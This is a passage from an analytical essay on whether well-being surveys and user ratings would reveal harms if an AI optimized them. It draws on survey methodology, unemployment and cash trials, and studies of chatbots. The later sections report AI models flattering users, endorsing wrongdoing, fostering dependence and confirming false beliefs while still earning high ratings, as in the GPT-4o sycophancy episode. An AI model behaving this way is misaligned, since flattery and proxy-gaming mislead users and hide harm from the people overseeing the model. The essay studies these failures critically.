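Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalysed 73 economics papers on well-being. If any ordered scale is allowed, about 60% of the estimates could change sign. If unevenness is below 0.15, only 18% could, and almost none of the statistically significant main results could. They also asked people to say more precisely where they stood within their chosen step, which made little difference to the results. So Bond and Lang seem right about what is logically possible, but wrong if they mean that the basic findings are unreliable in practice.

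But an optimizer needs the relative sizes of effects as well as their signs. For example, it needs a figure for how much income makes up for a lost job, and Kaiser and Lepinteur found that this figure could vary about tenfold under mild unevenness. The town with the new policy is also a realistic warning, since its unevenness is only about 0.09. A reversal requires a policy that raises some people's answers and lowers others', because no respacing can turn a gain into a loss if everyone's answer goes up. An AI trying to gain the last tenths of a point would probably make many trades that help some people at the expense of others.

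Using the median instead of the mean avoids the problem, because the middle person stays in the middle however large the steps between answers are. But when more than half of a population answers 10, the median is 10 whatever happens to everyone else. Medical Xpress (2019) reports that Lang would rather have governments look at suicide, longevity and illness.

### Near the top of the scale

Someone who already answers 10 can't report an improvement. An AI in the 9.8 society could therefore raise the average score only through people who answered 9 or less, and those people could be very different from one society to another, even if the average were the same.

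| Answers | Average | Standard deviation | Share at 4 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% at 10, 20% at 9 | 9.8 | 0.40 | 0% |
| 96% at 10, 4% at 5 | 9.8 | 0.98 | 0% |
| 98% at 10, 2% at 0 | 9.8 | 1.40 | 2% |

The first society is close to universal contentment, and the third has a small minority in misery. The OECD's count of people at 4 or below would include that minority but not the 4% who answer 5 in the second society. Publishing all the answers would show both groups.

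An average of 9.8 also requires at least 80% of people to answer 10. Many people in the British interviews never used the top of the scale. Fabian describes a ceiling effect, in which some respondents near the top may hold back because they can imagine something better. If more than a fifth of a population refused on principle to answer 10, an AI could reach 9.8 only by changing how those people used the scale.

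The ceiling can also hide losses when people are bunched near it and round their answers. Suppose everyone loses 0.3 points of latent satisfaction and answers with the nearest whole number. In an ordinary population, people are scattered between the steps, so about 30% drop to a lower answer and the average answer falls by about 0.3. But if everyone starts at 9.9, they all fall to 9.6 and still answer 10, so the average answer does not change.

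### How small a loss a survey can find

Even with a fixed scale and no ceiling, a survey needs a very large sample to find a small loss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of δ points between two surveys of different people, at the usual 5% significance level, each survey needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

respondents, where σ is the standard deviation of the answers. With a standard deviation of 2, which is typical of a 0–10 scale, the numbers are as follows.

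| Fall in the average | Respondents needed in each survey |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1,000 |
| 0.10 | 6,300 |
| 0.05 | 25,000 |
| 0.01 | 630,000 |

The Gallup polls that Prati and Senik used for the United States and Ukraine mostly had about 1,000 respondents a year, so they would often miss changes smaller than a quarter of a point. A fall of 0.05 points might go unnoticed even by the people who suffered it, but across ten million people it adds up to 500,000 points. In the German panel, a man who lost his job was about one point less satisfied in the first year, so the total is comparable to half a million men becoming unemployed, which would be in the news.

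Interviewing the same people twice reduces the number of people needed. If their two answers have a correlation of 0.6, about 10,000 people are enough to detect a fall of 0.05. In a society that averages 9.8, where nearly everyone answers 9 or 10, the standard deviation could be as low as 0.4, and 1,000 people in each survey would be enough, provided that the loss changed some of their answers.

Even an AI that questioned everyone would have to distinguish a real loss from a change in how people use the scale. Prati and Senik estimate that French respondents' use of the scale shifted by an average of about 0.12 points a year between 2016 and 2023, more than twice the loss of 0.05.

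## Experiments that remove work, choice or stimulation

Randomized experiments avoid much of the trouble with drifting scales because they compare groups at the same time. In most of them, researchers have given work or freedom of choice to people who lacked it, or left people with nothing to do for a few minutes. Few researchers would take away people's work or freedom of choice for years to see what happened.

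### Work and cash in refugee camps

If AI systems took over most jobs, governments could replace the lost wages with cash. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a job benefits people in ways that the same amount of money doesn't. The participants were 745 Rohingya refugees aged 18 to 45 in three camps in Bangladesh. They had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar, and Bangladesh doesn't allow them to take formal jobs. A typical man in the study spent two and a half hours a day completely idle. At the start, 78% of participants met a screening test's threshold for depression.

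The researchers randomly divided 149 camp blocks into three groups. In 83 blocks, they offered participants part-time work for eight weeks. Workers went around their block four times a day and marked on picture sheets what 15 of their neighbours were doing, so that aid organizations could plan better services. The work took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week, and paid 450 taka ($5.30) a week. In 33 blocks, participants received the same 450 taka for answering a five-minute weekly survey. In the remaining 33, the control group, participants received 50 taka for the survey.

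The main outcome was an index of seven measures. The table gives the effects of work and cash compared with the control group. Effects on the seven measures are in standard deviations, and positive numbers are improvements.

| Outcome | Effect of work | Effect of cash | *p*-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 0.21 | 0.06 | Below 0.001 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
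| Depression | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Stress | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Sense of control | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Self-worth | 0.14 | −0.09 | 0.002 |
| Sense of stability | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Sociability | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.29 |

Work raised the index almost four times as much as cash did. Work also had a larger effect on depression than a year-long counselling programme for Rohingya mothers in the Bangladesh camps, which had an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. Workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, where people can't improve their scores just by trying to please the researchers.

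Someone who had asked only about life satisfaction would probably have missed all this. Cash raised life satisfaction 78% as much as work did, and the remaining difference could easily be chance. A government with only that result might well choose cash, which is simpler to provide, without knowing that it had done almost nothing for depression or people's sense of control.

But these results don't rule out that life satisfaction reflects the value of work. Work raised life satisfaction more than it raised any other part of the index. The estimated difference between work and cash was 0.06 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of about −0.06 to 0.19, and the top of that range equals the difference the researchers found for sense of control. They also didn't test whether the difference was smaller for life satisfaction than for depression. If the estimates are right, a simple trial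 would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in life satisfaction, but only about 300 to detect the one in depression.

The participants recognized that the work benefited them. After the eight weeks, the researchers offered them one more week of work and asked for the lowest pay they would accept. Hussam and colleagues found that 66% were willing to give up a cash payment to keep working for free. The payment was as much as 200 taka, about the average participant's savings at the start. Some workers may have hoped that the extra week would lead to another job, although the researchers had told them that no more work would follow.

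Everyone knew about all three groups, so some of the difference in self-worth could come from disappointment among people who had hoped for a job and received only cash.

### What a job supplies besides pay

The theory behind the trial comes largely from *Marienthal* (1933), a study by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel of an Austrian factory town that lost its textile mill at the start of the Great Depression. The researchers counted library loans, timed how fast people walked down the main street and asked residents to record how they spent the day. Loans fell by about half in two years, although people had far more time to read and the library had stopped charging a fee. One woman who wanted her factory job back said that "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive".

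The researchers classed the largest group of families as resigned. These families looked after their homes and children, but they had no plans or hopes and had reduced their wants to the bare necessities. The researchers still described them as having a sense of relative well-being. This is the closest any of these studies comes to the adaptive preferences that worried Sen. These families might have scored fairly well on a satisfaction survey, but the library records and walking speeds would still have shown that something was wrong.

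Marienthal can't show how much of the damage came from losing work, because the families lost most of their income at the same time. The study also had no similar town with an open factory for comparison. Panel studies of unemployment later reduced the first problem by adjusting for income, and Hussam and colleagues removed it by paying both groups the same.

In a 1981 article, Jahoda listed what employment provides besides pay. It structures the day, brings people into contact with others outside the family, involves them in shared purposes, gives them status and keeps them active. Hussam and colleagues looked for signs of each of these in the camps, but could test only the first by experiment. They gave a random subset of workers a calendar showing all their working days in advance, and the calendar made no measurable difference. This is a weak test, since the other workers also had a schedule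 and learned it a week at a time.

Shared purpose and contact with other people don't seem to explain much of the benefit either. Workers had only about half a conversation more per day than cash recipients, and they had the extra conversations on days they didn't work. Work also had little effect on how people ranked themselves in the community once the researchers controlled for their rank in the family.

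The clearest evidence concerned status within the family. The researchers asked participants to rank themselves from 1 to 10, where 10 was the person who brought the most value to their family. Workers ranked themselves higher than cash recipients did. Nearly all of the difference came from men, whose rankings rose with work and seemed to fall with cash. Women's rankings rose by similar amounts with either. In a community that expects men to provide for their families, a payment for almost no work may have reminded the men that they weren't doing so.

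If this is the main reason work helped, the loss could be smaller in a society where nobody earned a living, since no man would be falling short of his neighbours. But people could find some other way to rank one another, and those at the bottom might feel no better than the men in the camps. However, workers' well-being fell by about 0.1 standard deviations for each day since they had last worked. Having a job, with the status it brings, can't easily explain this decline, because they were still employed on their days off.

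Relief from boredom doesn't seem to have been important. People who were more idle before the trial gained no more from work than others, and both groups reported spending their days in much the same way. But the researchers couldn't measure small changes in how people used their time, and many participants didn't keep track of the hours.

### Three years of cash

Cash trials in rich countries come closer to the conditions of an automated economy, because the payments are larger and last longer. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) discusses job guarantees and basic income as possible reforms of existing safety nets. The researchers who wrote it helped evaluate a job guarantee in Marienthal and a basic income in Germany. The largest of the detailed American trials, run by OpenResearch, paid 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month from 2020 to 2023, which raised their household income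 by about 40%. A control group of 2,000 people received $50 a month.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients of a guaranteed income were more satisfied with their lives and felt better in the first year, but these gains had shrunk and were no longer statistically significant by the second. By the end of the trial, recipients scored slightly lower than the control group, though the difference could have been chance. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern for stress and mental distress. Its estimates, averaged over the whole trial, ruled out an improvement in mental health of more than 0.03 standard deviations.

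Recipients were also 3.9 percentage points less likely to be in work, worked one to two hours less a week and earned about $1,800 less a year, not counting the payments. They spent most of the extra time on leisure. According to OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study*, they also came to see work as more important and planned more for the future.

Most recipients worked almost as much as before, and those who cut back chose to, so the fading gains should not be blamed on the loss of work. More likely, recipients got used to the money, although they could also have started to judge their lives by a higher standard. The pandemic is another possible explanation. It was most disruptive in the first year, when an extra $1,000 a month may have relieved people's worries more than it did later.

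The German trial, which paid a little over 100 people €1,200 a month for three years from 2021, had a different result. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found large improvements in mental health and well-being, and recipients slept better, spent more time with friends and felt more in control of their decisions. The organizers report on the Basic Income Pilot Project's website that recipients were more satisfied with their lives throughout the three years, found them more meaningful, and still did so six months after the last payment. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on whether people had a job.

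Bohmann and colleagues suggest that cash improves well-being if it lets people act on their own decisions and change their lives. This fits the German results but doesn't easily explain the American ones, since OpenResearch reports that its recipients also felt freer to plan and pursue goals. The Americans were poorer, and the German sample was much smaller, so the difference may have more to do with who took part. Swedish lottery winners also stayed more satisfied for years, which is closer to the German pattern.

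We can learn little about life without work from these trials, because people in them mostly kept working. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) reports that in 30 randomized American trials, the payments raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points. That average includes many small trials, so it doesn't cancel out the drop in the OpenResearch study, but cash clearly doesn't make large numbers of people stop working. However, few people could give up their jobs for a payment that was too small to live on and would end after three years. An AI-run economy could permanently pay people enough to live well, while offering them no jobs.

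### Choice in nursing homes

Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin's *The Effects of Choice and Enhanced Personal Responsibility for the Aged* (1976) describes the best-known experiment on everyday agency. The experiment involved 91 residents on two floors of a nursing home in Connecticut. On one floor, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for arranging their rooms and deciding how to spend their time. They could choose a plant to look after and which of two nights to watch a film. On the other floor, the administrator said that the staff were responsible for making the home a place where residents could be happy. These residents also received a plant, but the nurses watered it, and the staff told them which night they would see the film.

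Three weeks later, nurses who didn't know the purpose of the study judged that 93% of residents had improved on the floor where they had more choice, compared with 21% on the floor where the staff had promised to make them happy. Residents' answers to the happiness question also differed, with 48% of the first group saying they felt happier than before, compared with 25% of the second.

After 18 months, 7 of the 47 residents with more choice had died, compared with 13 of the 44 others. Rodin and Langer (1977) first reported this difference as clearly significant. A correction the following year gave a test statistic of 1.74, for a *p*-value of about 0.08, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Many accounts of the study still repeat the death rates without the correction.

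A more basic problem is that Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors to each condition, so they were comparing two units, however many people lived on them. A kinder nurse or an outbreak of flu on one floor could have produced the same results. The residents with more choice also received a speech that may have encouraged them in other ways.

In a related experiment, Richard Schulz (1976) divided 40 nursing-home residents into four groups and arranged for students to visit three of them. One group chose when visits happened and how long they lasted, one knew in advance when a visitor would come, and one received visitors at random times. The fourth group had no visits. Residents who controlled the visits did better than those with random visits or none, but no better than those who could only predict them. This suggests that measures of well-being may not protect agency, because an AI could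 give people a highly predictable life without letting them decide anything.

Schulz and Barbara Hanusa (1978) followed up with these residents and found that the groups that had benefited declined sharply after the visits ended. In the camps, by contrast, former workers still reported less stress and more control than the comparison group six weeks after their jobs ended. Losing something after getting used to it may be worse than never having it, at least for some people, and loss is the more relevant case for an economy that automates existing jobs.

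### Fifteen minutes with nothing to do

In *Just Think* (2014), Timothy Wilson and colleagues removed stimulation by asking people to sit alone in a bare room for between 6 and 15 minutes with only their thoughts. In one version, participants could also press a button to give themselves an electric shock. They had already felt the shock, and 42 of them had said they would pay to avoid feeling it again. Of those 42, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once during the 15 minutes. One of those 12 men pressed the button 190 times.

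News reports often presented this as proof that people would rather suffer pain than think. Kieran Fox and colleagues (2014) objected in *Is Thinking Really Aversive?* that participants' average ratings of the experience were close to the middle of the scale. More than half of those who could shock themselves never did, and some of the others may just have been curious. The pain was mild, so a single shock doesn't prove much about how unpleasant the wait was.

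Later experiments support the view that boredom contributed to the original result. *In search of boredom* (Danckert and Elpidorou, 2023) describes studies in which bored people gave themselves more shocks than sad people did. Danckert and Elpidorou consider curiosity a weak explanation of the original result, since the participants knew what the shock felt like.

Researchers disagree about what boredom is for. One theory is that it makes people look for something new, which resembles Yudkowsky's view of boredom as a preference for novelty. Danckert and Elpidorou reply that a regular family meal can be engaging without being new, and that an unfamiliar language can be new but boring. Another theory is that boredom is a signal that people could be doing something better. Danckert and Elpidorou cite a supporting experiment in which people left in a room with a half-finished Lego puzzle they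 weren't allowed to touch felt more bored than people in an empty room. But filling in a tax return also keeps people from better things, and so does being tired, which feels different from boredom.

Their own theory is that boredom signals a mismatch between how mentally engaged people are and how engaged they want to be. This can happen when a task is too easy, too hard or apparently pointless. The signal doesn't always help, because people who are easily bored often know they want to do something else but fail to find anything worthwhile.

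If boredom depends on the alternatives people can see, as the Lego experiment suggests, an AI could reduce it by giving people something worth doing or by keeping the alternatives out of sight. Either would lower the number of people who reported being bored. A heart monitor couldn't reliably identify who was bored, because Danckert and Elpidorou find no consistent physical sign of boredom. Bored people are sometimes restless and sometimes sleepy, so someone has to ask them.

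The pandemic was a much larger test of what happens when people lose their usual activities. Self-reported boredom rose in many countries during the early lockdowns, and people who were more bored tended to have worse mental health. But the increase in boredom was smaller than many had predicted, and people who found productive things to do coped better. Lockdowns also brought illness, isolation and money worries, so researchers can't tell how much of the distress came from boredom.

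### From deprived people to a near-optimal world

Self-reports seem able to register much of the harm of idleness and dependence, as long as the survey includes questions about them. In the camps, work and cash had similar effects on life satisfaction but very different effects on depression and sense of control. Critics of welfare metrics can cite this result, but defenders can reply that the researchers found the differences by asking people more than one question about how they felt. Langer and Rodin's residents, when asked whether they were happier, also reported a benefit from having choices. The resigned families in Marienthal are the most worrying exception, because they had come to expect very little.

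An effect like the one in the camps would probably not be noticeable in the 9.8 society's average satisfaction. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations would be 0.024 points on the scale. A measure of depression might not help much either if the AI had already treated nearly everyone who was depressed, because work would have few symptoms left to relieve.

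Nursing-home residents and refugees also start with very little choice or work, so a small amount may matter far more to them than to other people. Choosing which night to watch a film might mean a lot to someone who chooses almost nothing else. People in a rich society with hobbies, friends and clubs might miss their jobs much less. But the comparison could also understate the harm. Extra money made the refugees more satisfied because they were poor, and it would do less to compensate people who already had everything they wanted to buy.

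Duration is a bigger difference. People can become less depressed in eight weeks, but skills take longer to decay, and children take longer to grow up without expecting to need them. About three-quarters of the refugees had worked in Myanmar, and the nursing-home residents had run their own homes for decades, so most participants knew what they were missing. The woman with the AI assistant has gone ten years without making a serious decision, and a generation raised in her society might never have made one. A closer test would pay well-off people their full salaries to stop working for ten years and compare them with colleagues who carried on, but even those who stopped would remember having a job.

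## Trials and records of AI systems in use

Companies already train AI systems to increase certain measures, mostly ratings and amount of use, and many millions of people use these systems. A thumbs-up judges one conversation, often within minutes, so these systems can't show what would happen if an AI maximized life satisfaction, but they can show whether people give high ratings to something that makes them lose something else they value, and whether anyone notices.

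### An update that users liked

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. AI researchers call such flattery and excessive agreement sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, several reward signals score the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

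| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it, and later said the release was the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to training. If people tend to reward flattery, the reward signal and the trial will be wrong in the same direction.

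OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT-4o update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company attributed the model's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback, though this was an early assessment. The flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to recognize it within days, partly from users' feedback, but a milder version might have lasted much longer. The company published no figures on the effect and didn't report whether the update left anyone worse off.

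### Flattery in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how flattery affects people who ask for advice. They first found that 11 leading AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often, on average, than human advisers did. When forum members had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

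The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticized it. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the effect of an endorsing reply compared with a critical one, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

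| | First imagined dispute | Second imagined dispute | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again. Some described it as objective or honest when it had only repeated their own view. In the second experiment, people who thought the reply came from an AI trusted it less than people who thought it came from a human, but it influenced both groups about equally.

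An ordinary user trial would easily be large enough to detect this harm. Judging by the uncertainty ranges in the third experiment, a company would need roughly 150 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the higher ratings, and roughly 240 to detect the lower willingness to make up. But a thumbs-up button collects no information about the quarrel, so the company would learn only that people preferred the flattering version. Some of the loss also falls on the other person in the quarrel, who may never have used the chatbot and can't rate it, though average life satisfaction would at least include that person.

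There are several reasons to be cautious about these effects. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism but included no neutral reply, because participants often took attempts at neutrality as endorsement. Part of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologize than they would have been without advice. In the third experiment, nobody had established who was to blame, so some participants who became more confident may have been right. The researchers measured intentions after a single exchange and did not check who later made peace.

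Developers seem able to reduce flattery once they measure it directly. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude, the company's chatbot, what they should do in their personal lives. An automated grader found flattery in 9% of all these conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. Claude was also more likely to flatter people who had objected to what it said. Anthropic used these patterns to write practice scenarios for training Claude Opus 4.7, then tested the model by having it continue real conversations in which earlier models had flattered the user. In those about relationships, the new model flattered users about half as often as its predecessor. Anthropic doesn't claim that the practice scenarios caused the improvement, since much else had changed between the two models.

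### Letting a chatbot decide

A chatbot can also influence people by making judgements and decisions for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A conversation is disempowering if it moves someone in any of these directions.

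A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could disempower the user. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. When the second model rated a conversation moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had written.

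| What Claude might distort | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user relies on Claude to judge right and wrong | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

In the last row, signs of harm could be slightly more common than severe potential because they also appeared in moderate cases. Mild potential was much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

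These rates are rough. If the model wrongly marked one conversation in 6,000 as severe, those errors could account for every severe case in the last row. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The researchers could also have missed many cases, since someone who acts on bad advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

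To find out how users felt about these conversations, the researchers applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three types, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were below average where there were signs that people had made value judgements or taken actions that weren't really their own. These lower ratings are partly a result of the method, because the researchers identified such cases by looking for regret.

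The exception was people who adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, they still rated the conversations favourably. Some had ended relationships or lost money. If the company had asked for ratings a month later, people who regretted sending a message might have said so, but someone who believed that Claude had uncovered a conspiracy would probably still have given a thumbs-up.

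Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (also called a reward model). They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. The share of disempowering answers changed little when the model had more answers to choose from. Training on this preference model might therefore not make such answers more common, but it would do little to prevent them.

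Disempowerment potential became more common in user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether Claude's behaviour changed or whether different people were using and rating it.

The woman with the AI assistant would probably count as a severe case of disempowerment potential, because she has handed over decisions in so many parts of her life. Under the researchers' definition, whether she is actually disempowered depends on whether the choices fit her values. They don't treat deference or a lost skill as disempowering in itself, so her lost ability to make decisions would count only if she needed it to see her situation accurately or to act on her values, as she would if the assistant began to choose badly.

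Most people seem to stay more involved than she does. In a later pilot programme, Anthropic let outside researchers analyse roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. A group at Stanford found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude produced. But in more than half of conversations, people gave Claude tasks that affect others or are hard to undo.

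### Practising with help and working without it

A transcript doesn't show what people could have done without the chatbot, so researchers have to take it away to find out. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that did this with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, students practised on set problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help.

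The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with textbooks and notes, an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or a GPT-4 tutor. The tutor had the correct solutions and instructions to give hints without revealing the answers. The table gives average scores out of 1.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes only | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.42 (48% higher) | 0.27 (17% lower) |
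| Tutor that gave hints | 0.65 (127% higher) | 0.32 (1% lower) |

The ordinary chatbot lowered exam scores, but the true reduction could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. The tutor had no detectable effect on exam scores compared with textbooks. A company that used practice scores to choose between the two AI tools would have picked the tutor, which was also better for learning, but it would have greatly overestimated the tutor's benefit.

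An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that students who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less or done worse in the exam. Those who had used the tutor thought they had done significantly better. A survey of student satisfaction would therefore have missed the chatbot's harm and recorded a benefit from the tutor that didn't exist.

The researchers think students learned less because they used the ordinary chatbot to avoid working through the practice problems. The message they sent it most often was "What is the answer?" The chatbot answered the problems correctly only about half the time, but its mistakes don't seem to be the main reason students learned less. Better models may not solve this, since a chatbot that is always right gives students even less reason to do the work.

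*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with GPT-5, which the researchers had supplied with the correct answers. In the first experiment, American adults worked on 12 fraction problems, either alone or with the AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these, while those who had worked alone solved 74%.

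That comparison was unfair to the AI group. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with the AI could pass this test by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 with the AI, so the group that worked alone had probably lost more of its weakest members. In a second experiment, the researchers tested everyone's skill beforehand instead, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%). People who had used the AI were also slightly more likely to skip problems, but in this experiment the difference could have been due to chance.

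How people used the AI may matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, people who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% for people who never had it. But people chose how to use the AI, which makes these figures hard to interpret. Those who had it but said they didn't use it solved 89%, even though they had worked unaided, just like the people who never had it. This suggests that the people who avoided the AI were more able or more motivated to begin with.

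*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several other trials, which had conflicting results. In one, professional software engineers who used AI while learning a new set of programming tools scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards. In another, with 117 participants, ChatGPT improved people's essays but had no detectable effect on how much they learned.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a trial with 211 participants. A single session without AI raised students' test scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI increased that gain by roughly a quarter. A smaller benefit from AI remained a week later. Students with AI were more likely to break the rules of the first test, which could have inflated their scores. The gains from AI were concentrated among students who had asked it to explain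 concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they had to work without it.

Studies outside these trials also suggest that the effect varies. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people who had asked for AI help later solved about 11% fewer items per minute without it than people who had not asked. This may be because people who were worse at the puzzles were more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in their practice were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests where AI is banned.

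### Doctors after AI

Most of these experiments measure how much people learn while they have help, not whether experts lose skills they already have. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies to search the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before their clinics introduced an AI system that highlights suspicious areas, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the AI.

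Liu and colleagues class this evidence as largely correlational. Doctors were not randomly assigned to AI exposure, and the patients or the doctors' workload could have changed at the same time. If the decline is real, six more patients in every hundred went home with a growth that the doctors would once have found. Those patients would have felt relieved, and the doctors would have had no reason to think they had missed anything. A clinic could detect the harm only by comparing detection rates, which would require it to keep doing some examinations without AI.

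### Loneliness, feeds and apps that nobody wants to leave alone

Companies also measure success by how much people use a product. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and MIT reported a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day. They randomly assigned whether participants typed or spoke and what kinds of topics they discussed. Speaking seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with typing, but this advantage faded among people who used the chatbot heavily.

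People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers did not randomly assign how long people used it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one made people lonelier. Either way, if a company maximizes use, its most valuable customers would tend to be its loneliest.

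People on social media sometimes react to posts they don't want to see. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) tested this on Twitter by showing people posts from two versions of their own feed. One contained posts Twitter's algorithm selected to increase engagement, such as likes and replies, and the other contained the latest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm selected more posts that were angry or hostile to political opponents, and people didn't prefer the political posts it chose. But they slightly preferred its selection overall, so engagement was a somewhat useful proxy for what they wanted to see.

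Milli and colleagues also worked out that a feed ranked by what people said they wanted would contain less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with people's existing views. Showing people more posts they agree with resembles the problem with flattering chatbots, and asking people what they want would not solve it.

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found a harm that even a careful study of individual users would miss. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, they asked American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students kept using it. The average was $59. But TikTok users would have paid an average of $28 to have all the students, including themselves, give it up together. Instagram users would have needed an average of $47 to leave alone, but would have paid $10 to have everyone leave.

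| | Value of TikTok to the average user |
|---|---|
| If everyone else keeps using it | +$59 |
| Compared with nobody using it | −$28 |

Economists often estimate the benefit of a free product by asking how much people would need to be paid to give it up. Students needed an average of $59 to give up TikTok, which suggests that the app makes them much better off. But much of that $59 compensates them for being left out while everyone else is on the app, a harm that TikTok itself creates. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a collective trap. The results come from students and cover only a few weeks, so they don't establish that people in general would be happier without these platforms.

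An AI that tested a product by taking it away from a few random people could wrongly conclude that the product was good for them, because they would be less satisfied than everyone who still had it. To find out whether people would be better off if nobody had the product, the AI would have to remove it from whole communities and leave others as they were. An AI assistant could become a trap if people who managed their own affairs fell behind everyone who had one. Each person would then be right to want the assistant, even if most would prefer that nobody had it.

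### When the measure is a whole life

Life satisfaction reflects much more than a thumbs-up does, so an AI that maximized it would have reason to avoid some of these harms. If people lost friends because of flattery, they would probably rate their lives lower within months. Some patients with undetected growths would eventually become ill. But these losses would lower the metric late, and an AI that learned mainly from quick feedback could repeat the mistake many times before then.

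Other losses might never lower anyone's rating. If AI is always available, many of the Turkish students may never need the mathematics they missed.

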